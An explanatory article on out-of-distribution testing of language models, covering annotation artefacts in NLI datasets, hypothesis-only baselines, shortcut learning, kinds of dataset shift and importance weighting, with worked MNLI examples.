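# Covariate Shift and Challenge Datasets in Out-of-Distribution Testing of Language Models

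## How language models are tested and why a high score can mislead

Out-of-distribution testing means evaluating a machine-learning model on data that differ systematically from its training data. It became common in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, in the late 2010s, when researchers kept finding that models with excellent scores on the usual tests failed on slightly different ones. The usual test is simple and has a sound statistical justification, but people can draw the wrong conclusions from a high score.

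### Training, validation and test data

A supervised learning problem consists of inputs x, each with a correct output y, which for many language tasks is one of a few labels. Researchers collect many such pairs and divide them into three parts. A learning algorithm uses the *training set* to set the model's parameters. Researchers then use the *validation set*, which many papers call the development set, to compare candidate models, settings or stopping points and select the best. They use the *test set* only at the end, to measure the selected model's performance. If they try fifty settings and keep the one with the highest validation score, that score tends to be too high because they have partly selected for luck on those particular examples, and only fresh data can correct it.

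Data is normally divided into training and test sets at random. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this is done to make the test set "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) with regard to the training set. Examples are identically distributed if they all come from the same source, with the same probability of yielding any given pair (x, y). They are independent if the outcome of one draw does not affect the next. Ten sentences from a single news article are not independent, since they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. A test set is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training set, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

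What does a score on an ID test set establish? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the standard answer in exact form. For a model f and n test examples, the empirical error is the average loss

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which averages over the whole distribution instead of the sample. The empirical error is a valid measure of the expected error if the test data are independent of the model (nobody trained or tuned on them), if they are i.i.d. samples, and if there are enough of them. With 10,000 test examples the sampling noise is small: an accuracy of 90% carries a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But the guarantee extends only to the distribution that produced the data. A claim about a task,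 for instance that a model can recognise when one sentence follows from another, needs the further premise that the dataset represents the task, and no amount of test data from the same source will supply it.

For a long time few people worried about that premise, because scores kept rising. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, report that results on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later.

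### Which data count as training data

A modern language model has several training sets, rather than the single one in the textbook picture, because its developers build it in stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, without labels for any particular task. In *fine-tuning*, training continues on a smaller set of examples with correct answers, such as a few hundred thousand labelled sentence pairs. *Prompting* involves no training. A user describes the task in words, perhaps with some solved examples, and the model's parameters stay the same.

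The meaning of "the training data" depends on the model. For a model fine-tuned on one dataset, it usually means that dataset's training set, which anyone can download and inspect. A prompted model has no such set, so the phrase can only mean the pretraining text plus any instructions and dialogues the developer added afterwards, much of which is unpublished. Hupkes and colleagues classify experiments partly by where the difference in data lies, such as between pretraining and test data or between fine-tuning and test data. A test set can be out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data even if the pretraining text contains near copies of it.

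A description of a dataset as OOD is incomplete unless it names the training set, and uncertainty about that set can limit what test results show. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) traces errors of large language models to a learned association between sentence structure and subject area. The paper describes its results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 as speculative because the researchers could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2, the instruction data behind the association.

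### Two example tasks

*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence. Most datasets use three labels: entailment (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradiction (if the premise is true, the hypothesis is false) and neutral (neither). The Multi-Genre NLI corpus, or MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, contains this pair:

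- Premise: "Met my first girlfriend that way."
- Hypothesis: "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."

The label is contradiction, though one of the four people who checked it voted for neutral. MNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. The training data come from five of these genres. The test data are split into a *matched* part from the same five genres and a *mismatched* part from the other five. The collection method is modeled on that of the older Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), whose roughly 570,000 pairs all start from photograph captions.

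In *extractive question answering*, a model answers a question by selecting a span of text from a given passage. The standard dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), introduced by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), which contains 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", which comes from a paragraph stating that precipitation "falls under gravity".

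### How crowdsourced data acquire artefacts

Paid workers on internet platforms wrote SQuAD's questions and the hypotheses in both NLI corpora. MNLI workers received a premise and instructions to write one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Williams and colleagues counted 387 contributors, an average of more than 1,100 pairs each. People who have to invent so many contradictions will settle into a routine.

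Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reconstructed some of these routines from the data. For every word and label they computed the pointwise mutual information, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))], which is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Negations such as "nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction. So was "sleeping", because someone asleep is not doing what the caption describes. Entailed hypotheses had generic words ("animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar), and neutral ones often added a cause or purpose that the premise doesn't specify. Length was also informative, as half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns *annotation artefacts*. A few probably came from the instructions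 given to workers. In the sample from SNLI's designers, two dogs running through a field became animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most indicative of entailment.

The workers' habits skew the collection as a whole by tying certain words to certain labels far more closely than the task itself does. Each label can still be correct, since a sentence about a sleeping woman does contradict a caption about a running one.

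Datasets for tasks other than NLI have this problem too. *A survey of methods for revealing and overcoming weaknesses* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2022) mentions a numerical reasoning dataset in which the most frequent answer to "How many" questions is 2. It also mentions question-answering datasets in which a model can find some answers without the question or without the passage.

### The hypothesis-only experiments

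Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on the premise, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than always giving the most frequent label. Two groups tested this in 2018 by giving classifiers only the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, adapted InferSent, a neural network then competitive with the best systems on SNLI.

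| Accuracy without the premise (%) | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| InferSent variant (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

On SNLI, then, a classifier could ignore half of the problem and still get two thirds of the answers right.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets, and on six the model did better than always guessing the most frequent label. The relative gains were largest on the two corpora with worker-written hypotheses, but datasets built in other ways also contained clues to the label. In FN+, which was made by swapping single words for supposed paraphrases, bad swaps produced ungrammatical sentences, and these tended to be labelled "not entailed". SPR, whose hypotheses state properties of participants in an event, is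 harder to classify. The hypothesis-only model reached 86.6% on it, above the best published result of 80.6%, but many of the hypotheses, such as one stating that experts were sentient, are easy to judge from general knowledge. Using a regularity of the world in this way should not count as a fault. A high hypothesis-only score shows that the premise is often unnecessary, but finding out why requires looking at the data.

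It also doesn't show what a model trained on full pairs does. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into the examples that fastText had classified correctly (Easy) and the rest (Hard), then retested three strong NLI models. The best of them, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. On matched MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap suggests this, although Hard examples may be hard for other reasons too. The Hard part contains only examples that fastText got wrong, so much of DIIN's 72.7% must come from using the premise.

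Later evidence that newer models don't rely on cues such as negation words is weaker than it seems. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) deleted the premises from MNLI's development data and found that three pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, dropped to between 35% and 36% accuracy, about the score from always choosing the most frequent label. The paper interpreted this as a sign that the models make an unbiased guess. But a pair with no premise is unlike anything in ordinary NLI training data, so a model could fail on it and still rely on negation words whenever a premise is present.

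Researchers still use this check, and it is still needed when language models replace the crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. BERT fine-tuned on the hypotheses alone scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4's training hypotheses contained the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. By contrast, *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Such a low score is most reassuring when the classifier was trained on the dataset's own hypotheses, because a model that was only prompted has had no chance to learn which words go with which label.

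### Why a random split does not reveal the problem

Poliak and colleagues counted 108 SNLI hypotheses containing the word "sleeping", 88% of which are contradictions. If the hypotheses are randomly split into training and test sets, the proportion will be close to 88% in both. A model that learns to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "sleeping" will therefore be about as accurate on those test examples as on the training examples, and it will get credit for those answers. Schlegel and colleagues make the general point that a randomly chosen test set contains the same correlations as the rest of the data, so models that rely on them score well.

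No premise in MNLI occurs in more than one of the training, development and test sets, and Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD by article. These precautions prevent a model from scoring by memorising particular texts, but not from exploiting the workers' writing habits, because workers with the same instructions wrote the examples in every set. Changing the genre made little difference. The mismatched part of MNLI is OOD for the training set in topic and style, yet fastText scored only 1.6 points lower there, presumably because the workers kept the same habits.

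The test is statistically sound. It can meet all of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, and 67% is then a good estimate of how often fastText would be right on new SNLI hypotheses. The error is to read an SNLI score as a measure of the ability to recognise entailment.

### Spurious features, shortcuts and the turn to OOD tests

A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the task. The standard example is negation in natural language inference (NLI), where it predicts the label "contradiction". Schlegel and colleagues point out that a sentence pair can contain negation without being a contradiction, since "No cats are in the room" entails "No cats are under the bed". Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, report that most authors define spurious features as those that do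 not causally affect the label, that others define them as prediction rules that work for most examples but fail in general, and that researchers dispute which features count as spurious.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule a model has learned that relies on a spurious feature. A hypothesis-only experiment can show only that the data contain such a feature, not that a given model relies on it.

Detecting the shortcut requires different data, as Geirhos and colleagues show with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the right answers on an i.i.d. test set, so it cannot be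 used to tell which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

A model trained on an entailment dataset may have learned either entailment or a habit of the crowd workers who wrote the examples. To find out which, NLP researchers test it on sentences where the two give different answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in 2019 with HANS, a dataset aimed at models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Others collected test data from new sources, genres or groups of speakers. Hupkes and colleagues describe a large number of such studies, many of which found failures in models with state-of-the-art scores on random splits. Most of this work assumes covariate shift, which means that only the inputs have changed and the correct answer to any given input is still the same.

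## What covariate shift is

A labelled dataset is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with output y. Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x).

The factor p(x) is how often each input occurs, such as how many sentences come from telephone calls and how many from travel guides. p(y|x) is the distribution of correct outputs for a given input. It is a distribution rather than a single answer because competent readers disagree about some ambiguous inputs, as the people who checked MNLI did over the pair about the first girlfriend.

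Two datasets differ by *covariate shift* if the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between them but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), is the same for every input. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) Suppose a company trains a sentiment classifier on reviews of its current products and tests it on reviews of a product launched last week. The new reviews mention parts and problems that no training review mentioned, but the same text would get the same sentiment label in either dataset.

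### Concept shift, label shift and full shift

In a *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes, so the same input has different correct outputs in the two datasets. In the pure case, p(x) stays the same. For example, one team might label a set of comments for sentiment and another team label the same comments for toxicity, so that "positive" means toxic in the second dataset.

*Label shift* is easier to see when the joint distribution is factored the other way, as p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y). The label frequencies p(y) change, but p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each label, does not. Suppose a spam filter checks for one phrase that is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, a message with the phrase is spam with probability 10/11, or 91%. If spam falls to a tenth of all mail and nobody changes how they write, that probability falls to about 53%. So label shift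 can also change p(y|x). It leaves p(y|x) unchanged only where the input fully determines the label, because a probability of 0 or 1 does not depend on the label frequencies.

Both p(x) and p(y|x) can also change at once, which Hupkes and colleagues call a *full shift*. They give the example of "it doesn't run", which is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. If a classifier is trained on software reviews and tested on mascara reviews, most of the test sentences are new, and a few are familiar sentences whose correct label has flipped.

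These shifts can arise when the training set is a filtered sample of the test distribution. Let s(x, y) be the probability that a pair (x, y) passes the filter, so that p_train(x, y) is proportional to s(x, y) p_test(x, y). If s depends only on the input, for example because someone kept only short reviews, it cancels out of p(y|x) and the result is a covariate shift. If s depends only on the label, such as when someone keeps equal numbers of good and bad reviews, the result is a label shift. If a moderator deletes negative reviews only when they are long, s depends on both, and p(y|x) changes because a larger share of the remaining long reviews is positive.

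### The history of the term

Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). His examples were sample surveys and designed experiments, where the covariates in the observed sample follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues collected later work in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). In the book's closing discussion, Shimodaira recalls that he thought of the term to make a title, and that he concluded it had failed to convey the context when a colleague at a workshop asked about the name. He adds that covariate shift is only a special form of a wider problem that statisticians had long studied as incomplete data or selection bias.

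Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the same book gives a causal explanation for each kind of shift. His example for covariate shift is the risk of lung cancer given a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke, but it does not change the risk that goes with a given habit.

Researchers have never agreed on the terminology for dataset shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one that required p(y|x) to change, contrary to the others. They proposed reserving the term for problems in which the inputs cause the label, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. When the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, the counterpart is label shift, which they call "prior probability shift". Hupkes and colleagues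 cite this work but omit the causal condition. The condition would fit MNLI badly anyway, because workers were given the label first and wrote a hypothesis to match.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Frequencies of inputs | Correct outputs for each input | Population drift |
| Concept shift | Correct outputs for each input | Frequencies of inputs, in the pure case | Concept drift, label shift |
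| Label shift | Frequencies of labels | Distribution of inputs within each label | Prior probability shift |
| Full shift | Frequencies of inputs and correct outputs for each input | Neither factor | None standard |

"Label shift" appears in two rows, and its conflicting meanings are the ones most likely to mislead a reader of NLP papers. Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y|x), while noting that others call this concept shift. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "label distribution shift" for a change in p(y). Readers can be sure which change a paper means only by checking its formula.

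### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift it is possible, in principle, to work out how a model will do on the test distribution from labelled training-distribution data alone. The expected test loss of a fixed model f is an average over the test distribution:

R_test(f) = Σ_x Σ_y p_test(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y).

Factoring the joint distribution gives

R_test(f) = Σ_x p_test(x) Σ_y p_test(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y),

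which is true of any distribution. If the shift is a covariate shift, p_train(y|x) can replace p_test(y|x):

R_test(f) = Σ_x p_test(x) Σ_y p_train(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y).

The last step multiplies and divides by p_train(x):

R_test(f) = Σ_x p_train(x) [p_test(x) / p_train(x)] Σ_y p_train(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y) = E_train[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)],

where w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x) is the *importance weight*. An input three times as common in the test distribution as in the training distribution counts three times.

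Weighting the training loss by p_test(x)/p_train(x) requires *shared support*, which means that p_train(x) must be above zero wherever p_test(x) is. If some test inputs are impossible under the training distribution, the weighted loss leaves them out because the training average contains no terms for them. The weights average exactly 1 over the training distribution when support is shared. Otherwise, their average falls below 1 by the share of test inputs that the training distribution cannot produce.

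Without the covariate shift assumption, the same algebra would still work, but the weight would be p_test(x, y) / p_train(x, y), which nobody can estimate without labelled test data. The assumption removes the labels from the ratio, so a researcher needs only unlabelled test inputs and a way to estimate w(x). Counting does not work for whole sentences, because almost none of them recur. One alternative is to mix equal numbers of training and test inputs and train a classifier to guess where each came from. By Bayes' rule, w(x) equals the probability that x is a test input divided by the probability that it is a training input. A chapter by Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* develops a related method, which models neither distribution separately, and tests it on spam filtering and text classification. If the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly,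 the weights on the test inputs become infinite, which is a sign that the two distributions do not share support.

Shimodaira proposed the weights for training models. He showed that with large samples the density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true p(y|x). If some setting does, ordinary unweighted training is best. Storkey therefore doubted the value of reweighting. In his view, it lets a model that is too simple, such as a straight line through curved data, fit the region where the test inputs lie and ignore the rest, which saves computation but has no fundamental advantage over using a better model. Sugiyama answered this kind of criticism in the closing discussion. He argued that very flexible models have high variance on limited data, and that finding a model of the right size requires importance weights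 to estimate the test error of candidates that are misspecified. Gretton, whose chapter presents a method for estimating the weights, reported that with plenty of data and careful tuning the weighted and unweighted versions differed little.

This disagreement is about training. For measurement the identity holds for any fixed model, however badly specified, provided both assumptions hold.

### A worked example from MNLI

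In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined a crude rule for natural language inference, which answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", the rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one if it is "The actor was paid by the judge". They counted 2,158 examples in MNLI's training set that support the rule and 261 that contradict it.

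A model that gets every supporting example right and only 10% of the contradicting ones would score (2,158 + 26) / 2,419, or about 90%, on these pairs. Its failure would be even harder to see in the overall MNLI score, because the 261 contradicting pairs are less than a tenth of a percent of the corpus.

Now suppose a researcher builds a test set from the same pairs but draws half of it from each group, the balance that McCoy and colleagues chose for their challenge dataset HANS. The model scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%. Importance weighting gives the same figure without a new test set. Supporting pairs make up 89.2% of the original and 50% of the new set, so their weight is 0.5 / 0.892, about 0.56. Contradicting pairs go from 10.8% to 50%, so theirs is about 4.6. The weighted accuracy is

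0.892 × 0.56 × 1.00 + 0.108 × 4.63 × 0.10 ≈ 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55.

The weighting makes the estimate noisier because it now depends heavily on the 261 contradicting pairs, each of which counts as much as about eight supporting ones. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 2,419 weighted pairs carry roughly as much information as 930 unweighted ones.

### The type of shift depends on the description of the input

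If x is the full sentence pair, this is a covariate shift, because every pair keeps its label and only the frequencies of the pairs have changed.

Suppose instead that someone describes each pair by a single feature z, whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Every pair in the example has this property, so the distribution of z is the same in both sets. But p(entailment | overlap) falls from 0.89 to 0.5. Described this way, the same change of data is a concept shift. The two descriptions fit together because

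p(y|z) = Σ_x p(y|x) p(x|z).

The probability of a label given a feature is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs that have the feature. If the mix of those inputs changes, the average can change even though p(y|x) stays the same for every input.

The example is also a label shift. Within these 2,419 pairs, the supporting examples are exactly the entailments, so drawing more of the other pairs changes p(y) but not the distribution of pairs within each label. So it makes little sense to ask which type of shift separates two datasets without specifying how the inputs are described.

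This matters in practice because models differ in how much of the input they use. One of the four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, the Decomposable Attention model, ignores word order. The premises "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" contain the same words, so the model treats them as the same input, even when "entailment" is correct for one and wrong for the other. No training data could teach it to answer both correctly, but a model that uses word order could learn to tell them apart.

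### Where reweighting runs out of examples

The 55% figure came from a test set that reused MNLI's own pairs. When researchers write new pairs instead, as most do, the make-up of the 261 contradicting examples becomes important. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could classify all 133 correctly with a second crude rule, answering "contradiction" whenever the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks.

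A model that follows both rules gets the 133 right and the other 128 wrong, and scores about 95% on the original pairs. With the weights above, its predicted score on a half-and-half test set is 0.5 + 0.5 × 133/261, or 75%. But if the new test set contains no negation, and its contradicting half consists of swaps such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge", the model gets that entire half wrong and scores 50%. The prediction is too high because the weights account for the proportions of the two broad groups but not for the change in the mix of examples within them.

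Finer groups would help up to a point. Giving the negation pairs a weight of zero and the other 128 pairs a weight of about 9.4 would bring the estimate for this model to 50%. But this still treats 128 assorted pairs as a sample of whatever the test set contains. If none of them is a swap, shared support fails because there are no swaps to weight, and the model's performance on negation can't substitute for its performance on swaps.

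For whole sentences, there is no practical way to tell how often a test input could not have appeared in the training data. Almost any English sentence has some tiny probability of turning up in MNLI, and no finite sample could show that a particular one has none. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Shai Ben-David argues that if no input is likely to occur in both samples, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. The training examples could all have label 1 and the test examples all label 0, and one fixed labelling function could still have produced both. He calls the assumption "practically vacuous" unless the possible labelling functions are restricted, for example to those that a linear function approximates well. It seems right that something has to connect the new inputs to the old ones. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues,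 2024) makes the related point that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. In language research the connection usually comes from grammar and meaning, so a model that has learned who did what to whom in other sentences should cope when those roles are swapped. This is an expectation about how a good model behaves, and it is not part of the definition of covariate shift, which concerns only p(x) and p(y|x).

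### New kinds of input and changed correlations

The half-and-half test set and the test set of swaps pose different problems, and *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides terms for the difference. It assumes that one fixed rule labels the inputs in both the training data p and the test data q, so there is no concept shift in the full input. It then separates the features that determine the label from those that do not, and looks at how the second group can differ between p and q. Features in this group that have no shared support, p(z) q(z) = 0, produce *diversity shift*. Those that occur in both datasets but with p(y|z) ≠ q(y|z) produce *correlation shift*. Drawings in a style absent from the training pictures are an example of diversity shift. The standard example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, in which colour correlates with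 the label one way in training and the opposite way in testing.

With S for the features found in only one dataset and T for those found in both, their measures are

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. The definitions assume that each label is equally frequent in both datasets, which researchers can arrange by reweighting.

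Suppose half the pairs in each dataset are contradictions, and a fifth of the hypotheses in each contain a negation. Of the hypotheses with a negation, 80% are contradictions in training and 50% are in testing. Since the labels are balanced in both datasets, the contradiction rate among the remaining hypotheses must be 42.5% in training and 50% in testing. Then D_cor = ½ [0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15] = 0.12. If instead 30% of the test hypotheses used a construction absent from the training set, and every construction in the training set also appeared in the test set, D_div would be ½ × 0.3 = 0.15.

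Real datasets don't come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues trained a neural network to tell which dataset each labelled example came from, took the network's internal features as z, and used them to estimate the two integrals. They did this only for image datasets. Most of the datasets had a lot of one shift and little of the other, and most of the training methods designed for OOD data beat ordinary training on at most one of the two resulting groups of datasets. Even where these methods did better, the margin could be small. On the four datasets dominated by diversity shift, ordinary training averaged 70.5% accuracy and the best of fifteen alternatives averaged 71.1%.

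Importance weighting can correct a pure correlation shift because the training data contain every kind of example, even if some are rare, like the 261 contradicting pairs. In a diversity shift the relevant examples are missing, so performance depends on how the model extends what it learned. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) give evidence of this in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. They cut connected regions out of 40 tabular datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing regions. A model built from smooth curves lost less performance than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. Smoothness is a reasonable guess about how a numerical relationship continues across a gap, but it is less obvious what the equivalent would be for a sentence construction absent from the training data.

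### Why covariate shift became the usual assumption

Hupkes and colleagues found that OOD research considers covariate shift more often than any other kind of shift. They explain that if the same example has one label in the training data and another in the test data, it is unclear which answer should count as good generalisation. For example, a model trained on software reviews correctly learns that "it doesn't run" is a complaint, and it seems unfair to mark it down when the test reviews are about mascara, where the same phrase is praise. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays fixed, so an answer that was correct in training is still correct in the test, and a wrong answer is the model's own error.

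Two fairly marked tests can still differ in difficulty, because ambiguous inputs limit the accuracy of even a perfect model. Suppose that on some inputs only three in four readers agree with the majority label, so the best possible accuracy there is 75%, while all other inputs are clear. If the ambiguous inputs rise from 10% of the data to 40%, the best possible score drops from 97.5% to 90%. This is a pure covariate shift, and the 7.5-point drop has nothing to do with shortcuts.

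NLP researchers usually treat concept shift as an obstacle to remove before testing. They can fine-tune the model on data with the new labels or add the missing information to the input. For example, if every review begins with its product category, "software: it doesn't run" and "mascara: it doesn't run" are different inputs with different labels, and the concept shift has become a covariate shift. Prompts do the same for a change of task, since a request to judge sentiment and a request to judge toxicity are different inputs even when the comment is identical.

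The term "covariate shift" is now used very broadly. Li and colleagues apply it to three lines of research: tests on text from new domains, tests built to remove a dataset's biases, and tests that make small changes to an input to fool a model. In many of these studies, researchers treat p(y|x) as fixed by convention, and nobody has checked that it is. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that a change of domain may also change the correct labels, but they still classify such experiments as covariate shift if the underlying task is the same and the paper does not specify otherwise.

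## Whether the covariate shift assumption holds for text

Researchers who treat a change of text as a covariate shift, and then reason from the training data to the test data, rely on four premises:

1. The text alone fixes the label, or at least the odds of each label.
2. Both datasets label by the same convention.
3. The test inputs have shared support with the training inputs.
4. The model's representation, meaning the numbers into which it converts a text, keeps whatever in the text matters for the label.

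Covariate shift by definition requires only the first two conditions, which concern p(y|x). Estimating a model's test performance from training data, for example with importance weights, also requires the other two.

### Labels that depend on something outside the text

"It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. Suppose that 90% of the training reviews that consist of this sentence are about software, compared with 20% of the test reviews. A classifier that always calls the sentence negative is right 90% of the time on the training data and 20% of the time on the test data, although no reviewer has changed their use of words. With z for the product category,

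p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z|x).

The label distribution for a given sentence and product, p(y|x, z), is the same in both datasets, but p(y|x) changes because the mix of products behind the sentence, p(z|x), differs.

The usual reply is to name the product at the start of the input, which makes this a covariate shift. Hupkes and colleagues add that there may be no shift if the training and test data both contain both domains. But if every training review is about software, no training input begins with "mascara", so nothing in the training data shows that the sentence is praise in a mascara review. The label then depends only on the input, but the datasets no longer have shared support. The reply also requires someone to know which variable matters and to have recorded it, which is easy for a product category but usually not for sarcasm.

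### Different labelling conventions

Whether "Some of the students passed" entails "Not all of the students passed" depends on how the reader interprets "some". On a strict reading it does not, because "some" is still true if everyone passed. A pragmatic reader answers "entailment", assuming that a speaker who knew that everyone had passed would have said so. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that NLI was originally meant to model what a reasonable, attentive and informed person would infer, which favours the pragmatic reading. Crowd workers are often not told which reading to use. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) contrasts the dozens of pages of guidelines in some expert annotation projects with the few phrases that crowd workers get. Its own annotators split between "entailment" and "neutral" on sentences that leave an action unstated,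 like "she finished the novel", which suggests that she finished reading it.

Disagreement among annotators does not by itself violate the covariate shift assumption. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected judgements from 50 people per item in 2019, and *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that the disagreements they found were reproducible. If 60% of the readers behind each dataset would choose "entailment" for a pair and 40% would choose "neutral", p(y|x) for that pair is the same in both. The stored labels can still differ because of sampling noise, which looks like concept shift. A majority vote of five such readers gives "entailment" about 68% of the time, so two independent majority votes on the same pair disagree about 43% of the time.

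A real concept shift occurs when the 60% itself changes. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and traced some disagreements to uncertainty about what a sentence means, and others to annotators' biases and artefacts of the task. Uncertainty about a sentence's meaning should persist in any dataset that includes the sentence. Biases and task artefacts depend on who labels the data and with what instructions, so they can change when another team collects the test set.

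Researchers can also change the convention by editing texts automatically. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model fail, and it normally keeps the original's label. Li and colleagues warn that methods guided by a model's gradients can produce texts whose labels no longer match human judgement. One such method adds noise to a word's vector and picks the nearest real word, which may mean something else. If a reader would now label the text differently, the test counts the correct answer as an error.

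Li and colleagues also object to test sets that balance the labels, such as a paraphrase dataset in which high word overlap is equally common among paraphrases and non-paraphrases. They count a fixed p(y) among the assumptions of covariate shift. The usual definition allows p(y) to change as long as p(y|x) does not, so balancing the labels does not by itself necessarily violate the assumption.

### When the label comes before the text

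Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give a general argument about when p(y|x) should stay fixed. They assume that the process turning a cause into an effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. When an annotator reads a sentence and marks its grammatical structure, the text is the cause and the label is the effect, so p(y|x) describes the annotator's process. There is no reason to expect that process to change when the mix of sentences changes. When an opinion produces a review, the label is the cause. The stable process is then p(x|y), which describes how people with a given opinion write, and p(y|x) depends on how common each opinion is.

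The spam filter described earlier is another such case, since the sender's purpose comes before the message. When spam fell from half of all mail to a tenth, the chance that a message with the telltale phrase was spam fell from 91% to 53%. The phrase also became about a third as common, so both p(x) and p(y|x) changed. A researcher who noticed only that the phrase had become rarer and assumed covariate shift would still expect 91% of the messages containing it to be spam.

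*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) classifies common language tasks by whether the input or the output came first. In parsing and summarisation, people produce the output from the text. In review sentiment and in guessing an author's attributes, the output comes first. For question answering, the order depends on the dataset. SQuAD's workers wrote questions about information in a given passage, so the answer came first. Natural Questions started from search queries, and annotators then looked for answers. By the same criterion, the label comes first in MNLI, because its workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label.

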